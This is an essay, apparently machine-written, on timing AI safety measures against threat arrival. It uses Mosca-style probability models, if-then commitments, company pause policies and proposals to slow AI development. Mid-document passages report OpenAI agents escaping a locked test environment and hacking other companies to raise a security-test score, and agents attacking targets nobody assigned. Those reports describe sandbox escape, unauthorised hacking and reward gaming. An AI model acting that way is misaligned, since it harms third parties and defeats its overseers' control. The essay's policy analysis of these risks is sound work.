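Usually the length of the migration is uncertain too. Alam (2026), in *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN*, recommends giving each duration a range or testing several scenarios. This shows whether a plan could fail but not how likely it is to fail. For that, the planner replaces the test "is x + y greater than z?" with a probability:

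P(x + Y > Z)

Y and Z are capitalized because each can take many values, some more likely than others. When the shelf life (x) is zero, as it is for a safeguard on a developer's own servers, a simple formula applies.

We assume that the migration time and the threat arrival time each follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of each time follows a bell curve. This distribution suits durations because they can't be negative and because people tend to misjudge them by a factor, so that taking twice as long as expected is about as likely as taking half as long. We also assume that the two times are independent, meaning that learning one would not change our estimate of the other.

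The measure is late if Y is greater than Z, which is the same as ln Y − ln Z being greater than zero. The difference between two independent bell curves is another bell curve. Its centre is the difference between their centres, and its variance (the square of its spread) is the sum of their variances. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore:

P(late) = Φ((ln mY − ln mZ) / √(σY² + σZ²))

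- **mY and mZ** are the medians of the migration time and the threat arrival time, in years.
- **ln** is the natural logarithm.
- **σY and σZ** measure the uncertainty in each time. They are the standard deviations of ln Y and ln Z.
- **Φ** turns the result into a probability, using the standard bell curve. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(−1) is 16%.

Suppose the median arrival time is 4 years and σZ = 0.7, which gives an 80% range of about 1.6 to 9.8 years. Suppose also that σY = 0.4, so a migration with a median of 3 years has an 80% range of 1.8 to 5 years. The denominator is then √(0.16 + 0.49) ≈ 0.806.

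For a migration with a median of 12 years, the numerator is ln 12 − ln 4 = 1.099. Dividing by 0.806 gives 1.36, so the chance of being late is Φ(1.36), or about 91%. For a migration with a median of 3 years, the numerator is −0.288, the ratio is −0.36, and the chance of being late is about 36%.

The two migration times are similar to those for SHA-1. The web took about 12 years to stop using SHA-1 after the first attack. For most of that time there was no enforced deadline, and once browser makers set one, the change took only about 3 more years. The 4 years are not a forecast of when any AI capability will arrive. Some dangerous capabilities have already arrived, and others may be many years away.

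The 3-year migration is acceptable under the single-number rule because 3 is less than 4, even though it finishes late more than a third of the time. The median migration time would have to be about 17 months to reduce the chance of being late to 10%.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | 12-year migration is late | 3-year migration is late |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 91% | 36% |
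| Median arrival in 8 years | 69% | 11% |
| Median arrival in 2 years | 99% | 69% |
| Arrival more uncertain (σZ = 1.0) | 85% | 39% |
| Arrival less uncertain (σZ = 0.3) | 99% | 28% |

The medians matter only through their ratio, so halving the median migration time has the same effect as doubling the median time until the threat arrives. Greater uncertainty moves both results towards 50%. If a migration should finish in time, more uncertainty about when the threat will arrive makes failure more likely, because it raises the chance of an early arrival. People sometimes wrongly treat that uncertainty as a reason to relax.

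When the shelf life is above zero, no equally simple formula exists, but a computer can draw thousands of random pairs of Y and Z and count how often x + Y exceeds Z. A shelf life of one year raises the 3-year migration's chance of failure from 36% to 51%. Starting the work a year late has the same effect because it also adds one year to the total compared with Z.

The lognormal curve has a single peak, so it would fit Gershteyn and Alber's forecast poorly. It also assumes that the threat will eventually arrive. If there is a 20% chance that it never will, every probability of being late falls by a fifth, to 29% for the 3-year migration.

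### When part of the protection is in place

For the 12-year migration, starting a year late raises the chance of failure only from 91% to 93%. This small increase does not show that a slow measure can wait, because the calculation assumes the measure is worthless until the migration is finished, though it may have been protecting most people for years by then.

Let c(t) be the share protected at time t, and h(t) the rate of harm at that time if nobody were protected. Adding up the remaining harm over time gives:

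expected harm = ∫ h(t) × (1 − c(t)) dt

Suppose that from year 4, AI-assisted hackers would break into 100 hospitals a year if none had new defences. A programme protects hospitals at a steady rate and finishes in year 12. By year 4 it has covered a third of them, and the hackers break into about 267 between then and year 12. Under the all-or-nothing view, the total would have been 800. If the programme starts a year late, the total rises from 267 to about 338, so the delay that seemed to make a difference of two percentage points leads to about 70 more break-ins.

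These totals are for a known arrival date. When the date is uncertain, h(t) is 100 multiplied by the chance that the threat has arrived by time t. With the earlier forecast, that chance is 16% at year 2, so h(2) is 16 break-ins a year. Adding up the whole forecast gives 253 break-ins for the prompt start and 317 for the late one.

Two programmes with the same finishing date can also prevent very different amounts of harm. If hospitals followed SHA-1's pattern, with almost no change for nine years and then rapid change for three, hackers who arrived in year 4 would break into 650 of them instead of 267. The order in which hospitals are protected matters too, because those that face more attacks should count for more in c(t). If a quarter of the hospitals would suffer half of the attacks, protecting that quarter first brings c(t) to 50% in year 3 rather than year 6.

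This works for harms that shrink as coverage grows. Other attackers need only one weak point, such as one DNA supplier that doesn't screen its orders. If an attacker can make k attempts, each at a supplier chosen at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − c^k. With one attempt this is the 1 − c in the integral, but it changes quickly as k grows:

| Share of suppliers that screen | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
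|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Raising the share of migrated systems from 50% to 90% does almost nothing to stop a patient attacker, so the migration time, y, runs until the last systems have migrated. Measured that way, the migration away from SHA-1 took nearly 26 years rather than 12.

The table assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. Suppose suppliers report every order they reject, and half of those reports lead to an arrest. With 90% of suppliers screening, each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 45% chance of arrest. An attacker who keeps trying succeeds before being arrested only 18% of the time (10 divided by 55). Reporting rejected orders can therefore make partial coverage useful years before the last supplier joins.

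Some migrations can never be completed. Gershteyn and Alber estimate that about 2.3 million bitcoins, 12% of the supply, are dormant coins that their owners can never move to safer addresses. On that estimate, c(t) for Bitcoin can never exceed about 88%.

### When one time affects the other

The formula for the chance of being late assumed that the two times are independent, but AI progress could shorten both. In cryptography, Grover and colleagues examine how AI could speed up quantum computing by improving the machines' error correction and calibration. In their scenarios, the date when breaking RSA becomes more likely than not falls between 2029 and 2032. Grover and the colleagues all have ties to EnQuanta, which sells products that resist quantum attack. On the defenders' side, Animesh Shaw, who wrote *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, has also worked on using language models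 to find vulnerable cryptography in programs.

A correlation, ρ (rho), can represent this link. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the two times tend to be short together. The denominator of the formula becomes:

√(σY² + σZ² − 2ρσYσZ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between the two times, the 3-year migration is late 32% of the time instead of 36%, because an early threat now tends to come with a quick migration. The 12-year migration is late more often, 96% of the time instead of 91%. It finishes in time only if the threat comes unusually late relative to the migration, and the correlation makes that rarer.

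The two times can also be negatively correlated. If AI finds software flaws faster than a utility can install the fixes, rapid AI progress makes the threat arrive sooner and lengthens the utility's backlog. With ρ = −0.5, the 3-year migration is late 38% of the time and the 12-year one 87%. These shifts are smaller than those from doubling or halving either median, so a planner with limited time should refine the median estimates first.

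Warning signs also link the two times, because people work faster when a threat looks close. Suppose the threat arrives in year 4, a convincing warning comes in year 3, and everyone then works twice as fast. A 5-year migration has two years of work left at the warning, which now takes one year, so it finishes just in time. A 12-year migration has nine years of work left, which now takes four and a half, so it finishes three and a half years late. After a late warning, only projects that are nearly complete can finish in time. A plan that relies on such a warning should state who will notice it and what they will do faster.

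### How cryptographers have refined the rule

Several 2026 papers replace Mosca's yes-or-no test with a calculation of when to migrate or what to migrate first. *GAUGE*, by Bhanwar Gupta and Sanjeev Rana, treats migration as an optimal stopping problem, in which an organisation chooses each year whether to wait or migrate. Gupta and Rana find that the best policy is to keep watching the estimated probability that the threat will arrive and to migrate once it passes a threshold.

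In a simplified example, a company can save $500,000 in interest by putting off a $10 million migration for a year. If somebody later read that year's traffic, the damage would be $20 million. Waiting is worthwhile only while the chance of this is below 2.5%, the level at which the expected damage equals the $500,000 saved. If the arrival date were known, the policy would reduce to Mosca's rule.

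Gupta and Rana conclude that any official deadline contains a hidden judgement about acceptable risk. The 2035 deadline, for example, leaves long-lived records at much higher risk than short-lived ones, so Gupta and Rana recommend moving long-lived data earlier. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), government roadmaps now set deadlines without relying on any forecast of when a quantum computer will arrive. This gives everyone a date to work to, but the deadlines still contain a hidden judgement about acceptable risk.

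Shaw's *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* assigns each system a dollar cost per year of delay to determine which to fix first. The cost has one part for ordinary theft and another for quantum attack. The quantum part is the value of the new data the system sends each year, multiplied by the share an attacker could record and by the chance that a quantum computer arrives while the data are still sensitive and before an ordinary thief has taken them. An optional discount rate reduces the weight of later losses. The arrival probabilities come from a survey of 26 experts, who gave a 28% to 49% chance within 10 years and 51% to 70% within 15.

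Shaw applied the method to four public software systems. In an identity platform, the registration records sent in from enrolment centres ranked sixth when only ordinary theft was counted, at $10,000 a year. Because the records must stay secret for 50 years, the quantum part added about $800,000 a year and moved them to first place. In a banking system, the quantum part changed no rankings. The arrival date explained only 3% to 17% of the uncertainty in the quantum costs for the main records studied, while the value of the data and the amount sent each year explained 73% to 91%.

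Shaw based his assumptions for these inputs on public documents and had no real losses to check them against. The share due to the arrival date also depends on the ranges he chose. Still, the result is a useful warning for AI planners, who argue much more about when capabilities will arrive than about how much harm each year of delay would do.

Under the same method, a team that can do only one job at a time divides each job's yearly cost of delay by the years the job takes, and starts with the job that has the highest result. Suppose a government can secure hospitals in 3 years, at a cost of delay of 90 a year, or set up DNA screening in 1 year, at a cost of delay of 50 a year. The total cost of delay is 90 × 3 + 50 × 4 = 470 if the government starts with the hospitals, and 50 × 1 + 90 × 4 = 410 if it starts with the screening. The screening should come first, even though a year's delay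 to the hospitals does more harm. The rule is exact only if the yearly costs stay constant, but the cost of delaying an AI measure could rise steeply as the threat gets closer.

In *A Probabilistic Framework for Forecasting Cryptographic Security Under Quantum and Classical Threats*, Rosas-Bustos, Pecen and colleagues (2026) borrow a method for pricing financial options (rights to buy or sell something later at a fixed price). They estimate how a code's strength declines, infer whether it is highly secure, moderately secure or at risk, and calculate the value of keeping or replacing it. They update the estimate as news arrives and weight each report by its credibility, so one rumour can't dominate. This method would suit the weeks after the December 2026 warnings about unnamed codes, although somebody would still have to choose the credibility scores.

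### Why the models disagree

Simon Baradziej compared four families of models in 2026, and *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* summarises his results. In outline, the families work as follows:

| Family | What it compares | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mosca's rule | x + y with z | Start now if x + y is greater |
| Expected value | The average loss avoided with the cost of migrating | Migrate if the loss avoided is greater |
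| Real options | What one could learn by waiting with the harm from waiting | Wait while the learning is worth more |
| Risk prioritisation | The risks to different systems | Begin with the most exposed |

Baradziej traced their conflicting advice to three choices. One is how they represent when the threat will arrive, since a single date leaves out the early arrivals that a full distribution includes. Another is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. A loss of $100 million in 20 years counts as $67 million today at 2% a year but only $26 million at 7%. If the migration costs $40 million, it is justified at 2% but not at 7%. In Shaw's example, the registration records stopped ranking first at a discount rate of about 5%.

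The remaining choice is when to start counting the harm from copied data. Baradziej points out that an organisation whose traffic is being copied loses something every year it waits, because it can never get those copies back. A model that counts the loss only from the day somebody reads the data leaves this out, so waiting seems to keep every option open.

The same disagreement would arise over AI. Waiting to restrict a hosted model loses little if the developer can quickly withdraw the model. But if a decision about open weights or data on dangerous viruses is delayed, people make more copies each year that can't be recalled, so the usual argument for keeping options open favours acting early.

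### The case for waiting

Waiting can still be the right decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, starts from the standard economic result that a company should usually demand more than a small expected profit before making an irreversible investment with uncertain benefits, because the ability to wait is itself valuable. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) finds that delay is best when the alternatives are hard to tell apart and little is lost by waiting. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems likewise sometimes delay an instruction until it is clearer whether the pilot should climb or descend.

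Early safety measures can be wrong. *GAUGE* lists 22 mathematical foundations for codes. By 2025, researchers had broken 10 of them, at ages from 6 to 22 years. One of these, Rainbow, lasted 17 years, so even a long record of surviving attacks did not guarantee security. A sound replacement can also cause problems during installation. Alam warns that new software may leak secrets and that administrators may respond to failures by restoring weaker settings. AI safety measures have been tested less than most codes, and a law aimed at the wrong feature of AI may take years to amend.

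Planners can weigh the value of waiting against its downside. In the earlier example of the 3-year migration, there might be two possible designs, each equally likely to be the right one, and a year of research would show which. The first year of work would cost $10 million for each design, and everything spent on the wrong one would be wasted.

| Choice | Average waste | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|
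| Wait a year, then build the right design | None | 51% |
| Guess now, and start again if wrong | $5 million | 43% |
| Start both, and drop one after a year | $10 million | 36% |

Each step down the table costs another $5 million and cuts the chance of being late by about 7 percentage points. Both steps are therefore worthwhile if being late would do more than about $70 million of damage, and waiting is better if it would do less. A government should probably wait if the danger is a nuisance such as slightly more convincing spam, but it should start both designs if the danger is AI that helps someone make a pandemic weapon.

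Starting both is a form of the pilot that *Pilot Early, Commit Late* recommends. A pilot costs less than full deployment, keeps the later choice open, and lets an organisation learn things it would not learn by waiting. Other early spending is useful whichever design is chosen. INFORMS (2026) argues that the debate over which new code to choose distracts from the more basic problem that most companies can't change their cryptography quickly.

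Waiting may also make the work more expensive. Ur Rehman (2026), in *The Financial Impact of Delaying PQC Migration*, expects migrations to post-quantum cryptography to cost more as deadlines approach and organisations compete for the same specialists. In the table above, a higher price for late work would lower the $70 million threshold at which early action pays.

How long to wait depends on whether people learn faster than the danger grows. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes this trade-off for climate policy. Waiting can be best when evidence accumulates quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better when evidence accumulates slowly and a sudden, irreversible change could come soon.

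Evidence about what AI models can do has often arrived more slowly than new models. The laboratory trial with 153 novices tested models from mid-2025 and reported its results in February 2026. Two months later, Anthropic announced a model that it thought had probably passed the company's threshold for help with known biological weapons. Ord expects the uncertainty about transformative AI to last until shortly before it arrives, when only the bluntest responses will still be possible.

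He also concludes that governments should prepare for an early arrival but still start institutions and research that need a decade, because AI may come late. In the first example, the 12-year migration had a 9% chance of finishing in time, and the hospital programme of the same length prevented most of the break-ins even though it finished eight years late.

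## What can be done when a measure will not be ready in time?

When x + y is greater than z, people can start the work earlier, do it faster, delay the threat, or stop creating lasting exposures. Starting earlier helps only if the measure's latest safe start date has not passed. After that date, the other changes have to make up the shortfall.

### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer or regulator states in advance which capability will require which safety measure, and promises to delay the model if the measure isn't ready. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives an example in which the capability, or "tripwire", is giving a malicious user enough advice to have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of such a model may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice,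 and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't meet both conditions may not deploy or keep the model.

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He mainly argues that people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can accept the same commitment. Those who expect it soon also expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it is far away expect the commitment to require little more than some tests.

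Chris Painter, METR's policy director, makes the same argument in a conference talk (Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*). He adds, from advising companies, that managers tend to see the team that builds new models as the source of the company's products, and security as worthwhile but separate. Under an if-then commitment, unfinished security work could hold up the next model, so managers hire more people to do it. In a statement that Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic similarly said that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. These accounts are the best evidence that the commitments work, though they come from companies and their advisers.

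### When the trigger has to fire

Suppose a dangerous capability is 30 months away and the security upgrade it requires takes 24 months. Work has to begin by month 6. If the developer starts only when the capability arrives, the upgrade will not be finished until month 54, and the developer must either hold the model back for two years or use it without the protection. The trigger for starting work must therefore be one that a much weaker model would meet, at least 24 months before the dangerous capability arrives.

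How much weaker depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take an expert 160 hours, and that this length doubles every d months. Then:

trigger level = 160 hours × 2^(−y/d)

With a doubling time of four months, the triggers are:

| Time the measure takes (y) | Task length that should trigger the work |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 113 hours |
| 6 months | 57 hours |
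| 12 months | 20 hours |
| 24 months | 2.5 hours |

If progress then speeds up to a doubling every three months, the model goes from 2.5 to 160 hours in 18 months, and the 24-month upgrade is six months late even with the right trigger. A cautious developer would set the trigger below 2.5 hours.

Long lead times weaken the argument that if-then commitments avoid disputes about timelines. The argument holds for a filter that takes two months to put in place, because the developer spends almost nothing until the danger is close. But a two-year upgrade has to begin when models are nowhere near dangerous, and a sceptic can reasonably ask why the company is spending the money. The company would have to justify it with a forecast of when dangerous capabilities will arrive, which the commitment was supposed to make unnecessary.

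Developers can reduce the problem by starting preparation before a trigger is reached. If a company does 20 of the 24 months of work regardless, only the last four months need a trigger, which can be set at 80 hours. The group drafting a standard for RAND's highest security level similarly asks laboratories to be able to activate that level within six months. However, a company that prepares early may be preparing for a capability that never arrives.

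Karnofsky also recommends a "buffer", meaning that the work should start when tests suggest the tripwire is fairly near, and he notes that some company policies did this. He recommends it mainly because tests can understate a model's abilities. A buffer large enough to cover testing errors may still be far too short for measures that take a long time to build.

Tests are also becoming less useful as early triggers. Painter describes METR's attempt to write AI research tasks that would take experts eight hours. Models already did about as well on these tasks as people did in their first two hours, so the tasks would soon be too easy to show that a model lacked the ability. He suggests that future triggers might use incident reports or figures on how much companies use AI in their own research. Usage figures could give some warning, but an incident report usually comes too late because the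 harm has already happened.

### How the companies changed their policies

The early policies relied on a pause if a measure was not ready in time. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop developing or deploying models if its safeguards were not ready. Google DeepMind said in its 2024 framework, which Karnofsky quotes, that it would pause development or add more precise early-warning tests.

OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps, when it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". This is a smaller change than it sounds because the old policy already rated risk after safeguards. More importantly, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post on the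 revision, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do when a model reached a Critical threshold.

That omission mattered 16 months later. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 7 August OpenAI announced it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a different model, Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company was pausing any Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls, which it was still putting in place.

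Eleven days later, many of these projects were still on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company had left itself more time in biology, describing its planned safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the lower High threshold.

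OpenAI did pause, so the commitment had some effect. But the pause came after the trigger and a real incident, and the safety measures were only weeks late. A company is much less likely to accept a two-year pause.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company kept its existing safeguards but turned some future ones, including RAND's Security Level 4, into recommendations for the whole industry. Security Level 4, which has one of the longest migration times, is therefore no longer one of the company's own commitments. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

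The person who led the revision wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for making it seem like a binding promise. A critic replied in the comments that the old policy was clearly presented as unconditional, so making it depend on other companies was a massive change.

Instead of the pause, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of planned safety work and regular reports on risk. Anthropic says that since April its policy has let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews of those reports. A roadmap suits slow measures better than a capability trigger does, because work can start on a set date without waiting for a test result. But the roadmap does not require the company to hold back the model if the work falls behind.

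### Finishing the work faster

Governments, large buyers and companies that control access to a market can shorten y by setting a deadline and refusing anything that misses it, as browser makers did with SHA-1. A hospital chain, for example, could refuse to buy equipment that can't accept security updates, without waiting for a law. The drawbacks are higher prices, rushed work and the exclusion of suppliers that can't keep up. A buying rule also affects only suppliers that want the contract.

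Deadlines may help small AI companies less than security tools that take less staff time. Painter notes that fewer than 30 people can be enough to reach the frontier of AI research, and one person told him that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean halting the whole team's work. If security specialists built a system that many such companies could adopt, each company would need less time to put the requirements in place.

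Safety measures that can be replaced later also help, such as filters that run separately from the model, but they cost more to run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and is investing in models that test its internal barriers with simulated attacks. So far this is mostly an expectation, and it requires the defending model to be trustworthy. A company's own models may not be, since the agents that broke out in July belonged to the company they escaped from.

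### Holding a model back

A developer acting alone can lengthen z(wide) by releasing a model in stages or delaying an open release, though it loses some revenue. The delay helps only if defenders use the extra time, and they mostly failed to do so in the first months of Mythos Preview.

A pause by one company also delays the arrival of a dangerous capability by no more than that company's lead over its nearest rival. If the leading developer is 6 months from the capability and its nearest rival is 9 months away, a one-year pause by the leader delays the first arrival by only 3 months. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, calls this "burning a lead" in an essay on restraining AI development.

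Painter argues that if models elsewhere can already cause a catastrophe, pausing may not reduce the risk, and could increase it if the company that pauses was more careful than others or was helping defenders. An early proposal for these commitments would therefore have let a developer continue if it thought stopping would be worse. The developer would have had to tell the authorities, its staff and the public that the danger was now intolerable, and press for government action.

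The clause weakens a commitment most when competition is strongest. Painter thought developers would quite likely feel pressure to break their own limits because others were doing so, and Anthropic's revision a year later fits that prediction. He worried most that a company might break its limits while still claiming to manage the risk. An open admission at least gives governments rules that the companies have said they would accept if they applied to everyone.

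In November 2026 Anthropic adopted two delays on its own. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The difference is large if the wait applies to every generation of models. Suppose a dangerous capability is five generations away and each generation takes 11 weeks, so z is 55 weeks. A 14-day wait each time adds 10 weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days adds between 43 and 64 weeks, which roughly doubles z. These are upper limits, because researchers can do other useful work while they wait. Even a 90-day wait each time would not leave enough time for a security project that takes three years.

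### Agreed limits on capability

A shared limit could keep companies from overtaking a competitor that pauses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. If everyone complied, z could not end before the required safety work was finished.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea a week later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports two principles: limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that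 broke the rules.

Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word), the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the word that actually comes next), and:

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives the correct word a probability of one in eight every time has a perplexity of 8, and lower numbers are better. Developers usually measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He credits OpenAI with publishing its scores even though this puts the company at some disadvantage, since competitors can see how far it has got.

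Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details:

- **It misses later training.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic's internal index of overall ability gives them 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
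- **Companies could evade it.** A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less able.
- **It could encourage riskier methods.** Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

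Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people want to prevent but harder to measure, as METR has found. The two companies agree there should be shared measures, but nobody has yet tested whether a limit based on them would hold.

### The arguments about slowing down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing the whole industry. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and in the July incident a group of agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks spending an extra year or two on research into controlling AI would greatly reduce the risk. A pause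 in 2023 made little sense to him because models then were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study.

His first step is to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so they can check whether a company keeps its commitments. Anthropic has promised to do this. The next step is for companies in democratic countries to adopt common limits. This would need government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Agreement with authoritarian governments would be even harder to verify.

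In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked for the ability to slow development, not an immediate pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) goes further, calling for a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. A year or two is enough time to put many laboratory safeguards and some state laws in place. A decade would also be enough for secure chips and buildings, and most of the work on old equipment.

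Carlsmith uses an example to show that a country may do better by not racing if its rival doesn't race either. Many people think such cooperation is impossible because they assume each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing to build it first lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if the rival is rushing, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the rival is going slowly. The best choice therefore depends on what each side believes about the other, so ways to check compliance are valuable. The example fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because it would then rush in either case.

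Carlsmith supports building the ability to slow down, but he lists serious risks. An international agreement could concentrate control over AI in a few hands. A badly designed one could give authoritarian governments the lead. Chips and methods might also keep improving during a pause, so that capabilities jump when it ends, before society has had a chance to adapt.

Delay also has a cost in lives if advanced AI would cure diseases. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the decision to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If p is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when:

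(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any p below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Those figures compare launching now with never launching. Waiting makes sense if safety research reduces the risk quickly enough. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of people die in each year of delay. If the risk today is 20%, waiting a year lowers the average person's chance of a good outcome by about 2 percentage points (2.5% of 80%), so research must cut the risk by more than that to justify the wait. If research halves the risk every year, the first year removes 10 points, the second 5 and the third 2.5, which is about where waiting stops being worthwhile. If research removes only 1 point a year, it is better to launch immediately. In most of Bostrom's cases the best delay is less than ten years. He often favours reaching the capability quickly and then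 pausing briefly before full deployment, but he warns that a poorly run pause could do more harm than good.

Bostrom's result depends heavily on counting only people who are already alive. He notes that in his earlier work, which also counted future generations, very long delays could be best because extinction would prevent all of those lives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats even a 10% chance of extinction as a reason for governments to consider drastic action, while in Bostrom's simplest model a 10% risk is easily worth taking. The model also assumes enormous medical benefits, so it has little bearing on a short delay to one dangerous capability, such as expert hacking, because that delay would not hold up a cure for ageing.

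### Adding fewer lasting exposures

Developers can reduce x by keeping a model on their own servers until the missing safety measure is ready. Karnofsky suggests a possible if-then rule under which developers must not openly release the weights of a model that crosses a tripwire. He is cautious about this rule because open models have large benefits, and some risks may justify better security for closed models without justifying a ban on open ones.

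The timing rule gives the length of such a restriction. Suppose developers need 24 months to make open-weight models that resist tampering (y), and each release stays worth exploiting for 24 months (x). Suppose also that 36 months from now, new techniques will let people turn ordinary open-weight models into dangerous ones (z). The shortfall, x + y − z, is 12 months. Any unprotected model released after month 12 would still be worth exploiting when the techniques arrive, so developers would need to hold back unprotected releases from month 12 until the tamper-resistant models are ready in month 24. In general, the restriction runs from z − x to y, which is as long as the shortfall.

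This works only if nearly all developers who can build such models take part, and if researchers find a way to make the models resist tampering, which is far from certain. A single company that holds back its weights while others publish equivalent ones loses users and protects almost nobody. Governments could enforce a common rule within their own countries, but no one has tried this with open weights on a large scale.

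Buyers and research funders can act with less coordination. A utility that stops buying controllers without update mechanisms reduces its future exposure whatever other utilities do, though it will face higher prices or have less equipment to choose from. New data on dangerous viruses have such a long shelf life that z − x is already in the past on almost any forecast. Funders and database operators who want to restrict the most sensitive data therefore have no reason to wait for a capability trigger, though the controls would slow some legitimate research.
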